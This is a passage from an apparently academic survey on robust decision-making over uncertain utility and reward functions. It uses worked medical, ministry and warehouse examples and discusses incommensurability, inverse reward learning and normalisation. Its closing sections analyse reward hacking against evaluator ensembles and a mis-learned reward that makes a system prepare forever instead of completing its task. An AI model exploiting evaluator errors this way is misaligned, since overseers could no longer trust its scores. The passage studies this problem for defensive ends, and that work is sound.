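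The assumption of risk aversion removed more functions than any answer did. Without it, the set of possible pairs would start as a triangle six times as large. After the same three answers, q could be as low as 0.5, the worst case of radiotherapy would fall to 0.35, and maximin would pick the drug. The patient's treatment therefore depends on this assumption, although she never answered a question about risk aversion in general.

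### The same method for reward functions

AI researchers had already used questions to narrow a set of reward functions. In work first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between situations and earns a reward for each action it takes. They asked a user about one uncertain reward at a time, with questions of the form "Is the reward for this action in this situation at least b?" A yes raises the lower limit on that reward to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b.

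A process with many situations has too many rewards to ask about them all. One of Regan and Boutilier's strategies for choosing questions is to halve the widest remaining interval. Another weights each interval by how often the relevant action comes up, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that gives the current one its largest regret, so it asks nothing about situations that neither policy reaches. In a 2010 follow-up, they sped up the calculation by finding the policies that are best under at least one reward function in the set, since only these are needed to compute regret.

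The user can stop asking questions once the largest regret is small enough, so the size of the set follows from the procedure and isn't chosen in advance. After three answers, radiotherapy's largest regret is 0.105, at p = 0.7 and q = 0.85. A fourth question could target that corner by asking the patient to choose between one year for certain and a 60% chance of three years. If she takes the gamble, radiotherapy's largest regret falls to 0.04. If she takes the certain year, the drug becomes the better choice, with a largest regret of 0.03. A doctor willing to tolerate a regret of 0.05 could stop after either answer.

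This stopping rule involves no failure rate or probability distribution. But someone has to decide how much regret is tolerable, on a scale from "no extra years" to "three extra years", and trust that the answers have not ruled out the right utility function.

### A ball around a nominal utility

Some decision makers have a utility function in mind but doubt that it is exactly right. For this case, *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (Wu and Xu, 2022) uses a ball, the set of all permitted functions within a chosen distance of that nominal function. The distance used is the Kantorovich distance, which for increasing functions on the same 0-to-1 scale is the area between the two curves.

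Suppose the doctor's best guess for the patient, before any questions, is p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, and that every function is concave and linear between whole years. Lowering p by 0.1 and q by 0.05 gives a function at a distance of 0.15 from the guess. Under the guess, the drug scores 0.6 and radiotherapy 0.595. Maximin selects the drug up to a radius of about 0.017, radiotherapy from there to about 0.39, and the operation above that. The doctor must still judge whether an error of 0.017 is plausible, because the geometry doesn't determine that.

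A set built from a person's answers has no parameter for its size, which depends on the shape the analyst assumed for the utility function, the questions asked and when the questioning stopped. The analyst can set the size of a ball around a nominal utility function by choosing its radius, but that radius usually doesn't correspond to anything the person has said. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) offers both constructions, one based on the person's comparisons and the other on a nominal function.

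An analyst can at least measure how much a larger set lowers the best achievable worst case. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, blend a small set with a larger one that contains it, using a parameter κ that runs from 0 (the small set) to 1 (the large one). They prove that the best achievable worst case falls as κ rises, but that each equal step lowers it by no more than the step before. For a fixed decision, the worst case over the blend is a weighted average of its worst cases over the two sets, so it is a straight line in κ. The best decision at each κ is the one whose line is highest there, and the curve formed by the highest of these falling lines can only get flatter as κ rises. An analyst who plots this curve and finds the first drops acceptable therefore knows that later steps of the same size won't cause larger ones. The theorem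 doesn't require a probability that any function is correct.

### A portfolio for an invented investor

Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra tried their method on an invented investor called John, who puts in $1 and could end with between $0 and $2. His nominal utility function is S-shaped, so he avoids risk when ahead and seeks it when behind. Losing his dollar lowers his utility twice as much as gaining another dollar raises it. At κ = 0, his utility function must match the nominal one. At κ = 1, its slope at any point may be between half and twice the nominal slope.

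John also told the analyst that his expected utility was between 0.50 and 0.55 for a gamble spread evenly from $0 to $2, and between 0.75 and 0.80 for a gamble weighted towards high outcomes. The researchers gave him eight assets, including bonds, share indexes and gold, and treated each of 22 years of returns as equally likely. They approximated the utility functions at 300 random points and solved for the best portfolio as κ rose in steps of 0.1.

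No function met all the conditions until κ reached 0.4. The conflict arises because the nominal function, by the researchers' formula, values the evenly spread gamble at about 0.59, outside the range John gave. At κ = 0.4 the best portfolio had 39% in a broad index of American shares, 54% in foreign shares and nothing in the NASDAQ index. At κ = 0.5 the broad American index fell to 3%, and NASDAQ rose to 39%. From there to κ = 1 the portfolio barely changed, ending at 41% NASDAQ and 58% foreign shares.

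Other runs in the same study cast doubt on whether every size above 0.5 would give the same advice. At κ = 1, with 900 random points instead of 300, the split was again 41% NASDAQ and 58% foreign. With 1,200 points it reversed, to 58% NASDAQ and 41% foreign, but the worst-case score was 0.6438 both times. The solver reached its ten-hour limit before finishing the larger run, so the reversed split was only the best it had found. Very different portfolios evidently score almost the same, so the score is better established than the portfolio, and the steadiness across κ may be partly due to the particular 300 points used. Because John is invented, the study also can't show whether a set of this kind would have contained a real investor's attitude.

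### When the answers leave nothing

John's case shows that a single answer can make a set empty. If the patient had preferred a 30% chance of three years to one certain year, p could be no higher than 0.3, but risk aversion requires it to be at least 1/3. Her preferences would have been consistent, but they would have conflicted with the doctor's assumption that she was risk-averse.

An empty set can also make a program's output misleading. By convention the minimum over an empty set is plus infinity, so every decision appears to have an infinitely good worst case. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra therefore assign an empty set a value of minus infinity. An analyst has to check that at least one function remains in the set before relying on the result.

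Suppose that in March the patient preferred one certain year to an even chance of three, so p is at least 0.5. When the doctor asks again in May, the patient prefers a 45% chance of three years to the certain year, so p is at most 0.45. Researchers can continue in several ways, each based on a different interpretation of the disagreement.

**Error allowances.** The analyst may assume that the patient has one fixed utility function and reports it imprecisely. Each answer then removes only functions that violate it by more than some allowance. Here the set is empty unless the allowance on each answer is at least 0.025, and at 0.025 it contains only p = 0.475. This apparent precision comes from the conflict between the answers. An analyst who stops at the smallest workable allowance will always get a thin set like this one, however badly the answers conflict, so the allowance has to come from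 evidence about how large people's reporting errors are. (Raising κ did the same thing in John's study, and the portfolio was least stable at 0.4, just after the set stopped being empty.) A designer could cap the total of the allowances, as Bertsimas and Sim capped the total of the errors with Γ. But their failure rate would require the errors in different answers to be independent, and one misleading phrase could bias all the answers in the same direction.

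**Random utility.** In *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suppose instead that a person's preferences themselves vary, perhaps with mood or situation. In their example, Hannah can't decide between two jackets. She rates jacket A at 0.9 in one frame of mind and 0.4 in the other, and jacket B at 0.5 in both. Maximin over the two utility functions picks B. But if her past shopping shows that she is in the first frame of mind at least half the time, A averages at least 0.65 and is the better choice.

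The unknown is now a probability distribution over utility functions, and the analyst protects against the worst distribution in a set. The set can again be sized statistically, because repeated answers are a sample from the unknown distribution. Hu, Zhang and colleagues use either an ellipsoid around the sample average or a region built by resampling the answers, and set the size of either by choosing a confidence level. They favour resampling when there are few answers, since the ellipsoid can then be extremely large. However, the confidence level concerns how a person's preferences vary, and a region that captures this well may not help the analyst decide which preference deserves to count. The result of averaging also depends on how far apart the scores are. Hannah gets jacket A whenever she is in the first frame of mind more than a fifth of the time, because A scores so much higher in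 that frame of mind.

**Stage-dependent utility.** Liu, Chen and Xu allow utility to depend on what has happened so far, so the two answers need not conflict. Their example is wearing a mask, which had a very different value at the peak of the COVID-19 epidemic than in normal times. Their set contains sequences of utility functions, with one function for each stage and each history of outside events, so an answer given in March constrains only the functions for March.

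This also affects planning. If a single function must be used at every stage, the function that is worst for the whole plan may not be the worst for the part that remains, so the decision maker may later want to abandon a plan that looked best at the start. Liu, Chen and Xu give an example of this. They prove that, under moderate conditions, the problem doesn't arise if the worst function can differ from state to state, and the analyst can then solve for the plan backwards from the last stage. However, the analyst has to ask more questions, because an answer about one state may reveal little about another. In their model, the history consists of outside events, not the decision maker's own choices.

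If the patient's only options are the drug and the operation, these approaches disagree about her treatment. With the smallest error allowance, the operation beats the drug by 0.48 to 0.475. Under random utility, with the lowest p that each answer permits, the drug is better only if she is in her March frame of mind at least 88% of the time. Under stage-dependent utility, she should have had the drug in March and should have the operation in May. Her two answers fit all three approaches, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds, and that choice can matter more than the size of the set.

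### One person with one true function

The basic method assumes that there is one decision maker with a true utility function, that this person answers honestly, and that each answer can only shrink the set. Random utility drops the assumption of a single fixed function, and stage-dependent utility allows later stages to have functions that earlier answers would have excluded. Error allowances cover honest mistakes but give little protection against deliberate misreporting. No elicitation method can resolve the philosophical question of whether a true function exists at all.

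The starting set also has to contain the right function, because later answers can't restore one that the analyst never included. Wu, Haskell and colleagues illustrate this with an invented customer comparing two mobile phones. Under the customer's real rule, the phones score 1.980 and 1.970. A standard utility formula fitted to the customer gives 1.723 and 1.724, which reverses the ranking. The example shows that an assumed formula can change a choice, although the gaps are tiny and the researchers chose the numbers. They therefore start from a much broader class of functions, which need not be average utilities. They assume only that more is better and that a mixture of two prospects is never worse than the less attractive one.

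Several variants allow for more than one person. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, handle stakeholders who can't reach a consensus by judging each option by the function of the group member who likes it least. They also let the analyst score an option by how far it exceeds a benchmark under each function. If the smallest excess is zero or more, the option is at least as good as the benchmark under every function in the set. With "do nothing" as the benchmark, this is the status-quo test. Wu, Haskell and colleagues suggest asking all of a company's senior managers about investments and using the most conservative estimate of the group's preferences.

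Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, finds a worst-case utility function for each expert separately, then calculates the experts' weights, starting from the decision maker's ranking of their importance. Such a ranking may be acceptable when a public body picks an emergency supplier, as in Wang's example, but a ministry would find it much harder to defend a ranking of citizens.

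With a group, the analyst has to decide whether to combine the answers before or after building the sets. If everyone's answers are used to narrow one common set, incompatible answers leave it empty. For example, if one citizen puts the weight on years of life at 0.5 or less and another at 0.7 or more, no weight satisfies both. The analyst can instead build a set for each citizen and protect against every function in any of them. This combined set is empty only if every citizen's set is, but it grows with each new citizen whose view falls outside it. Further questions will narrow each citizen's interval, but the ministry's range will still have to stretch from 0.5 to 0.7.

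## Arguments about whether a value function can be true, probable or refuted

Philosophers and AI researchers dispute three assumptions an engineer would make about the ministry's range: that it reflects ignorance about one right number, that more evidence would narrow it, and that the ministry could state the probability that it contains the right number.

### Is one weight correct?

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. The student found neither option better. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) calls such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. The usual evidence is the small-improvement test. If the options were equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. So if the student learns that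 he could contribute slightly more to the war and still finds neither option better, the options were not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

The health plans fit this pattern if a reasonable person could adopt any w from 0.5 to 0.7. M is better than A at 0.5 and worse at 0.7, and adding 0.1 to both of M's scores changes neither comparison. Both scores must rise by 1.3, M's largest regret, before M is at least as good as A at every weight in the range. The test can therefore help to size a set. If someone thinks M would need another 1.3 points on each score before it was clearly the better plan, the top of their range is 0.7.

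When a set of value functions describes a person's values, more data about her choices locates the ends of the set more precisely but does not bring them closer together. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated a person with two utility functions. She chose an option if it was better on both functions, and otherwise kept both options. From 100 of her choices, a learning program recovered both functions, except that their values were stretched in a way that kept the options in the same order. More choices would reduce the uncertainty about each function, but there would still be two. The researchers had told the program to look for two functions, so the simulation shows how to estimate such a set but is not evidence that real people have one.

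Wang argues that robust optimisation assumes a correct set of weights exists, which incommensurability rules out. He suggests giving an AI system several reward functions, each with a different permissible weighting. The system acts when they all favour the same option and otherwise reports a hard choice. He has not tested the idea. An oversized uncertainty set in engineering only adds expense, but an oversized set of permissible weightings would make the system report hard choices where people see none. If the set were too small, the system would settle choices that it should have referred to someone.

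Wang also notes that robust optimisation usually works with continuous ranges, while his proposal uses separate weightings. This difference can affect which plans remain. Suppose only the weights 0.2 and 0.6 are permissible. B is best at 0.2 and A is best at 0.6, so Isaac Levi's rule, which keeps only the options that are best under at least one function, would discard M. If the weights in between are also permissible, Levi's rule keeps M, because M is best from 1/3 to 5/9. Amartya Sen's more lenient rule discards an option only if some other option beats it under every function, and it keeps M in both cases. A designer who adopts Levi's rule therefore has to decide whether the set has gaps as well as what its endpoints are.

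Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and concludes that there are no correct weights to discover. He argues that keeping a list of undominated options only postpones the decision, because the system must still do one thing, and choosing it always takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision. The four plans support this. With w from 0.5 to 0.7, maximin picks M, as a ministry certain that w was 0.5 would, while minimax regret picks A. Spizzirri's argument is not a proof, and he concedes that he has not shown that every possible workaround fails.

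Benavoli and colleagues prove results about what happens when researchers hide incomparability. People who rate AI answers usually have to pick one of two. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, combines them using a new random weight each time. Suppose a citizen's weight averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She prefers A to M whenever the weight exceeds 5/9, which happens about 67% of the time. She always prefers M to the status quo, because M is better on both scores. A program that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 33% of her choices between A and M as mistakes.

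The researchers then give an assistant three options: act, do nothing or hand the decision back to her. They prove that if the assistant is certain of her utility function and regards her as prone to error, handing the decision back is never its best option. If she is rational and may answer that two options are incomparable, no other option dominates handing it back. The proofs assume Bayesian reasoning, honest answers and an assistant that aims only at her utility. They also assume a person with two utility functions, so they can't establish that anyone has two. Wang also doubts the remedy, since few people could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or from being unsure.

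A moral realist, who holds that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, can reply that a correct weight exists and that people are bad at finding it. But realism does not guarantee an exact weight, since the moral truth might be a range. Wang imagines ethicists who all agree, with certainty, that several precise weightings are permissible. He grants that a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, leave no hard choices. A ministry that adopted one of them could treat its range of weights as ignorance of the correct one, but it would have to defend the theory to citizens who reject it.

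Others look for the correct weight in idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information and no bias. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and that preferences can't settle this. For example, a citizen might put w at 0.5 while she is in chronic pain and at 0.7 once she recovers. Pain may have distorted her judgement, or recovery may have made her forget something relevant. Edelman and colleagues offer only an argument, but it identifies a real gap in the method. Even a perfect idealisation might leave her with a range of weights.

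Some philosophers hold instead that incompleteness is only ignorance, meaning that one option is better but we don't know which. Wang calls this a minority view and sets it aside without arguing against it. The small-improvement test can't refute it, because someone who doesn't know which of two plans is much better still won't know after one of them improves by 0.1 of a point. Sartre's student might foresee every consequence and still not know how much a mother's misery weighs against a contribution to the war. If this view is right, it makes sense to ask whether a set contains the true weight, but the view provides no way to check.

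Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow single reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. A hospital that has agreed on an exchange rate for its budget might be an example. It could still be uncertain about how to apply that rate, which is much closer to the warehouse firm's problem.

### What behaviour can reveal

Suppose that each citizen does have one true weight, and the ministry tries to discover it by watching what she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of a person's behaviour into her reward function and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all her skill, bias and error. They assume that the observer can predict the behaviour perfectly. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function,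 some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove it, they take a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

A citizen who picks A may hold w = 0.7 and choose well. She may instead hold w = 0.2, which makes A the worst of the four plans, and choose as badly as possible. Or she may always pick the first item on a list, in which case her w could be anything. Watching her for longer may not help, because some planner will fit the longer record too.

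A set of every reward function that fits her behaviour would therefore exclude nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because the set contains the negative of every function. At w = 0.7, the plans score between 2.4 and 7. M scores 5.7, so its regret is 1.3, or 3.3 if every score changes sign. For any plan these two regrets add up to 4.6, so one of them must be at least 2.3.

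Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to contain enough to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the explanation that she would act this way whatever she valued adds almost nothing to that minimum length. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length. They prove both results for programming languages that can express the necessary operations briefly. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

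They also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the empty ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the empty ones. They support this with evidence that bias is complicated and that people disagree about what is rational. For instance, irrelevant digits affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

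People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often reach the same verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable, and they hope that a few such assumptions and enough data could recover the rest. A common assumption is that a person picks better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that under this assumption, behaviour determines the reward function only up to an arbitrary number attached to each situation, even if the observer knows how actions lead from one situation to another and how heavily the person discounts the future.

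*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how many numbers are missing when rewards are inferred from observed choices. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The observed choice frequencies supply only 30 independent numbers, since they add up to 1 in every situation. The analyst has to supply the other ten, for example by fixing the reward of one action in each situation. The reward functions that fit the observed choices all lead to the same behaviour in the same surroundings, so it does no harm there to pick the wrong one, but it can matter if a system uses the inferred rewards somewhere new.

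The assumed formula is also hard to refute. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits the formula under some reward function. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the formula describes the person. If the formula is wrong, the method still returns one reward function, which may not be the person's.

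An interval for w depends on how much error is assumed. A citizen who never errs and picks A over M must have a w of at least 5/9. If she might misjudge the difference between the plans by up to 0.5 points, her w could be as low as 0.5. If she might misjudge it by up to 5 points, her choice is consistent with any w.

Researchers can measure errors directly if they already know what people are trying to achieve. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a program on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it. The program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a theory of human error. They prove that with enough data its inferences become as good on average as the behaviour allows, if people behave the same way in training and in use. The program came close to the best possible score on an earlier benchmark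 of flawed behaviour. It also inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations of simulated robot tasks as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

This answer is convincing when an experimenter can assign the goal. A record of past cases with known rewards would even allow conformal calibration of a set. But calibration requires the true rewards, and no one can assign a citizen a moral weight and then watch how she acts on it. Extending the program to moral goals would mean assuming that people err about them in the same way as they do about assigned goals. Schwarzer and colleagues also review work on wrong assumptions of this sort, including a proof by Hong and colleagues that in some settings an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. In those settings, a designer can't make up for a slightly wrong assumption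 by slightly widening the margin.

### What 95% could mean for a moral weight

For lorry loads, 95% coverage means that the next load will fall inside the set at least 95% of the time. A single moral weight has no next case, so a ministry that claims 95% coverage for a set of such weights must mean something else.

The probability of a value function might mean a degree of belief. The learning program used by Benavoli and colleagues starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, updates it with each choice and draws a 95% band around its estimate. Researchers can check how often such bands contain the hidden function in a simulation, where they know that function, but not with a real person. The band also depends on the starting distribution, and being ignorant of the function doesn't settle which distribution to start with.

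Suppose two officials know only that w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The first treats all values of w in that range as equally likely. The second treats all values of the exchange rate between the two goods, w/(1 − w), as equally likely from 0.25 to 4, which is the same range. M is better than A if w is below 5/9, which means an exchange rate below 1.25. The first official gives this a probability of 59%, and the second gives it 27%. A few years of orders would bring their estimates together if they disagreed about demand, but if there is no correct moral weight, their percentages are not probabilities of anything.

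Surveys offer a better interpretation. A ministry can ask a random sample of citizens for their weights, and the share of answers that fall in an interval is an ordinary frequency. Conformal calibration works here as it does for loads, provided the next citizen comes from the same population. "90% coverage" then means that the interval contains the weights of 90% of citizens, and the ministry can check this by surveying more people.

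Suppose the survey finds that 90% of citizens hold a w between 0.6 and 0.7, and the other 10% hold 0.2. The narrowest interval with 90% coverage runs from 0.6 to 0.7, and over that interval maximin picks A. At the minority's weight, A is worth 2, the status quo 3 and M 5.2, so the ministry has chosen a plan that a tenth of citizens consider worse than the status quo. If it had kept 0.2 in the set, maximin would have picked M, which gives the majority between 0.4 and 1.3 points less than A and the minority 3.2 more, if the two groups' points are comparable.

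A 10% failure rate means something different for the warehouse firm than for the ministry. The firm has both good and bad years, so it can offset one against the other. The ministry's failures all fall on the same citizens, and will do so again in each later decision that depends on this weight. Many other sets also contain 90% of citizens, including some that keep the minority and drop part of the majority. Choosing the narrowest interval tends to exclude the citizens whose values differ most from the others', so a technical choice about the set's shape determines whose values are included.

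If the majority's weights average 0.65, A has the higher average score across all citizens, at 6.05 against about 5.61 for M. This does not justify using the 90% set to choose A, because the average takes account of how badly the minority fares. It would favour M if A were worth less than about −2.5 to them, while the 90% set would still lead to A even if A were worth −100 to them. A ministry that wants to rely on averages should therefore use them directly instead of trimming a set.

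The share of people who hold a weight is also not the probability that it is correct. A large majority would be strong evidence if each citizen were an independent, fallible judge of the true weight, but citizens who grew up with the same schools and newspapers are not independent and may share an error. Surveys do let coverage be defined as a frequency, the share of citizens whose weights are in the set. This frequency measures representation, so the ministry needs a political reason for stopping at 90% and cannot justify that figure by a tolerated rate of error.

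### No common unit

Maximin compares scores across value functions, so they must all be in the same unit, which the evidence about values may not provide. Benavoli and colleagues note that a program learning from simple choices can recover a utility function only up to a transformation that preserves the order of the options. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that rescaling a single function is harmless. When a system protects against several functions, however, rescaling one of them can change the decision.

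Two value functions, with w = 0.6 and w = 0.2, give plans A, B, M and S scores of (6, 3.2, 5.6, 3) and (2, 6.4, 5.2, 3) respectively. Maximin picks M, whose worst score is 5.2. Multiplying the second function by 5 does not change how it ranks the plans, but maximin now picks A, because the second function's scores are too high to set A's worst case. Minimax regret picks M before the multiplication and B after it, because larger scores also mean larger regrets. The same rescaling thus gives the holder of w = 0.2 their worst plan under maximin and their best under minimax regret.

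Ordinary conventions have the same effect as the factor of 5, which may look contrived. The ministry has so far required the two weights to add up to 1. It could instead set the weight on life gained to 1 under every function, or set the weight on pain relief to 1.

| Convention | Worst scores of A, B, M and S | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 2, 3.2, 5.2, 3 | M |
| Second function multiplied by 5 | 6, 3.2, 5.6, 3 | A |
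| A point of life counts as 1 | 10, 5.3, 9.3, 5 | A |
| A point of pain relief counts as 1 | 2.5, 8, 6.5, 3.75 | B |
| Range normalisation | 0, 0.07, 0.73, 0 | M |
| Variance normalisation | −1.24, −0.92, 0.60, −1.07 | M |

The last two rows show the usual responses to the problem. Range normalisation rescales each function so that its lowest-scoring option gets 0 and its highest-scoring option gets 1. Variance normalisation subtracts each function's average over the options and divides by its standard deviation, which gives all the functions the same spread. Multiplying a function by 5 doesn't change its normalised scores under either method. Both methods assume that every function should have equal influence when nobody can compare strength of preference across them.

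Range normalisation depends on the highest and lowest scores on the menu. Suppose an official adds a drastic plan that scores 40 on life and −50 on pain relief. It's worth 4 at w = 0.6 and −32 at w = 0.2, so neither function ranks it first. But it widens the second function's range, so A's raw score of 2, which used to normalise to 0, now normalises to 0.89. M's worst normalised score is now 0.87, so maximin switches from M to A. Anyone who controls the menu can therefore change the decision by adding a plan that neither function ranks first.

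Variance normalisation depends on how many times each option appears. If officials list ten more versions of plan B that differ only in their paperwork, the averages and spreads change, and maximin switches from M to B. To prevent this, the ministry would have to decide which plans are different enough to count separately, which is partly a judgement about what matters. Extra copies don't affect range normalisation.

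Both methods also discard information about how much is at stake. One citizen may think the four plans almost equally good, while another may expect one of them to be a catastrophe. After normalisation, their functions have the same range or the same spread. Someone who believes strong feelings should count for more will reject this, but then has to explain how to measure their strength.

Fixed reference points would make the scale independent of the menu. The doctor in the earlier example used "no extra years" and "three extra years" whatever treatments were available. This works well for one patient, but the problem returns between citizens because the result depends on which reference points are chosen. Counting a point of life as 1 leads to A, while counting a point of pain relief as 1 leads to B.

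Some comparisons don't require a common unit. Multiplying a value function by a positive number never changes whether it ranks a plan above the status quo, so the status-quo test gives the same result under every convention in the table. With these two functions, B and M pass the test and A fails. But the test can't be used to choose between B and M. Moving from M to B loses 2.4 points at w = 0.6 and gains 1.2 at w = 0.2, and the ministry can't weigh that loss against that gain without a common unit.

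## Theory of the worst case: indifferent nature, the optimiser's own search, and people with a stake

Maximin treats a decision as a game in which the planner picks an option and an opponent then picks the member of the set that gives that option its lowest score. The warehouse firm has no such opponent, since next year's customers will place their orders without knowing which plan it chose. The opponent is a device for checking every value in the set, which the planner fixes before the game begins.

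A guarantee of this kind holds even against hostility. If the share w stays between 0.6 and 0.7, plan A averages at least 6, even if a rival places orders to spoil the plan. Claims about how likely w is to stay in that interval are less secure. Suppose the firm chose the interval because w fell inside it in 19 of the past 20 years. A rival who had seen the plan could push w below 0.6 every year, and the record would not predict this because it comes from customers who were not reacting to the plan.

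The firm can trust its figures because neither the limits of the set nor the errors in its scores depend on what the firm chooses. With value functions, both may depend on the choice. An optimiser that compares many options tends to find options whose scores are wrong, and people who care about the outcome can shape the set through their answers.

### Why search finds overstated scores

Suppose a depot holds 1,000 crates that each weigh 20 kg, but a faulty machine labelled each one 18 kg or 22 kg with equal probability. Across the depot, the errors are independent and average zero. A planner who wants the lightest load picks 100 crates with 18 kg labels. The load weighs 200 kg more than its listed total, because the planner has picked only crates whose labels are too low. The budget rule's margin for a 1% failure rate was about 49 kg, but the bound behind it holds only if the errors still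 average zero after the planner has chosen the load. Full intervals would have covered the excess, since they allow for 2 kg on every crate.

This is the optimiser's curse, in which whoever picks the best score tends to pick one that is too high, even if the scores were right on average beforehand. At w = 0.6, plans A, M, B and S are worth 6, 5.6, 3.2 and 3. Suppose an evaluator independently scores each plan 1 point too high or too low with equal probability. The winning plan's score is too high three times in four, and by 0.5 on average. A quarter of the time M displaces A, which loses 0.4 points of real value, or 0.1 on average. If officials add ten close variants of A, each with its own error, the winner's score is almost always 1 too high, but the ministry loses almost nothing because the winner is nearly always a version of A. The overstatement in the score and the loss of real value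 therefore need separate bounds.

### Errors that every evaluator shares

A designer might hope to avoid the curse by using several evaluators, since an option would then have to fool all of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when this helps. Their evaluators are reward models or language models that score answers on a common scale. In the simplest version, each evaluator's error on an answer is c + u. The part c is the same for every evaluator, each evaluator has its own u, and all the parts are independent and average zero. For a panel of J evaluators:

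- the error in the panel's average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the panel's disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, has an expected value of Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared part c does not appear in the formula for disagreement because it moves every score equally. The two panels below each have four evaluators, and every evaluator's error has a total variance of 1.

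| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| Mostly separate errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The panel with mostly shared errors shows a ninth of the disagreement and has nearly three times the error variance. A designer who set the size of an admissible set by the spread of its members would therefore choose the smaller set for the less reliable panel. Adding evaluators hardly helps, since a hundred of them with mostly shared errors are worth about 1.1 independent ones. (A panel of four real models was worth about 1.5.)

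Better statistics on the same scores can't recover the error that all evaluators share. We could add any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero to the true quality, subtract it from every evaluator's error, and get the same scores. The scores are therefore consistent both with an excellent answer that the panel rates correctly and with a poor answer that the whole panel overrates.

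Afrin and Shihab then bound the effect of search on a system that draws K answers and returns the one with the highest average score. They assume that the system draws the answers from a distribution specified in advance, that the errors in the average score have mean zero over that distribution, and that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. For any positive number λ, the largest of K such errors is on average at most ln K/λ + λv/2. The best choice of λ turns this bound into √(2v ln K). Apart from any constant offset that affects all answers to the question equally, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most this much on average. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice this bound.

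If the errors follow bell curves, v is the variance in the last column of the table. Going from 16 answers to 256 raises the overstatement bound from about 2.3 to 3.2 for the panel with mostly shared errors, and from about 1.3 to 1.9 for the other. A margin for overstatement therefore has to grow with the number of answers searched, whereas an ordinary uncertainty set that contains the true number protects every plan, however many the planner compares. The overstatement bound also holds for maximin, because the lowest score on a panel is never above its average, but the bound on lost quality does not carry over in the same way.

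The bound still holds if the system uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, provided the errors meet a condition. Given everything the system has seen, they must still average zero, with the same limit on large errors. A system that trains for a long time against one panel may learn where the panel's scores are too high, which would break this condition. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover fully co-evolving training.

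Estimating the shared part takes an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its noise can't be told apart from an error that all the evaluators share. Two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, because the noise then averages out when the analyst multiplies the two sets of estimated errors together. In a test on maths questions, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful certificate, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that it would take about 100,000. A program could check those answers, but nothing comparable can check a moral weight.

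Shared errors can come from the way people answer questions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider people who judge a situation partly by what they expect it to lead to, a habit that Regan and Boutilier had also noticed. A standard learning method that doesn't account for this habit will assign the value of the end to the means. If everyone has the habit, asking more people and training more reward models on their answers will repeat the error.

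A small error of this kind can do serious harm. Suppose a repeating project consists of 100 days of waiting, one day of preparation worth −1 and one day of success worth 20. Completing it each time yields an average of about 0.19 a day. If the learned reward gives preparation +1 instead of −1, preparing for ever scores 1 a day and completing the project scores only 0.21, so the system prepares for ever, at a true value of −1 a day. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a result of this kind for one small model and give only informal arguments that it extends to realistic settings.

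### A value that no member contains

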